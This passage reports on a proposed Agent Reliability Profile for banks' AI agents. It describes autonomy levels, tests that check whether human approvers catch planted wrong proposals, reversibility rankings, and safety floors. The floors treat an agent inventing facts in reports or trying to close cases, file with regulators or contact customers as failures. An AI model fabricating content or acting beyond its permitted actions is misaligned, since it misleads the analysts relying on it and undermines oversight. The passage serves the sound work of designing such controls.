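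In a September 2026 working draft, Mike Hsu and colleagues try to measure that weakness as part of a wider proposal for banks and other financial firms. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a United States bank regulator. The draft proposes an Agent Reliability Profile, a document in which a firm makes a limited claim about one agent and gives the evidence for it.

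The profile covers a particular installation, including its model, harness, tools and login permissions. A vendor's test of the same product is useful evidence but can't replace a test of the agent as the bank has set it up. The firm specifies the kind of work the agent does, which actions it may and may not take, what controls surround it, and how independently it works. The draft defines five levels of independence:

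| Level | What the agent does | Who or what takes over when it can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task |
| T1 | Carries out single actions on request | The person, throughout |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, throughout |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handoff |
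| T4 | Works without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

The level depends on how people behave as well as on the settings. Hsu and colleagues would classify a supposed T2 agent as T3 if approval logs show that reviewers accept everything almost immediately. They suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. A firm could also insert harmless but wrong proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. This would directly estimate *q*, the share of mistakes a review stops.

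The draft ranks actions mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading and drafting rank lowest, followed by notifying a customer, and then by moving funds, filing with a regulator and changing access permissions. By this measure alone, an agent that reads files on its own is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

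The firm must set minimum results, which the draft calls floors, before it can issue a profile. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile, however good the agent's average performance. In one example, an agent investigates alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do, while an analyst makes each decision. The agent fails if it invents a fact in a report, or if it tries to close a case, make a regulatory filing or contact a customer. It must also recognize requests outside its assigned work at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but the example gives no number for this threshold.

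Floors deal with rare, serious mistakes better than an average score does, but only if the firm tests the agent enough times. Hsu and colleagues do not settle how many runs a firm should require when errors could have serious consequences.

In their examples, a profile expires after a month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change significantly. The profile has to include the source of its evidence, which can be the firm's documents, the firm's tests or an independent assessor's tests.

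The proposal could fill a regulatory gap in the United States, where the federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their April 2026 guidance on model risk. But the two lower grades of evidence rely on firms assessing themselves, and firms have an incentive to describe their agents favorably. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested the profiles on real installations, and they say it is still an open question which measures best predict incidents.
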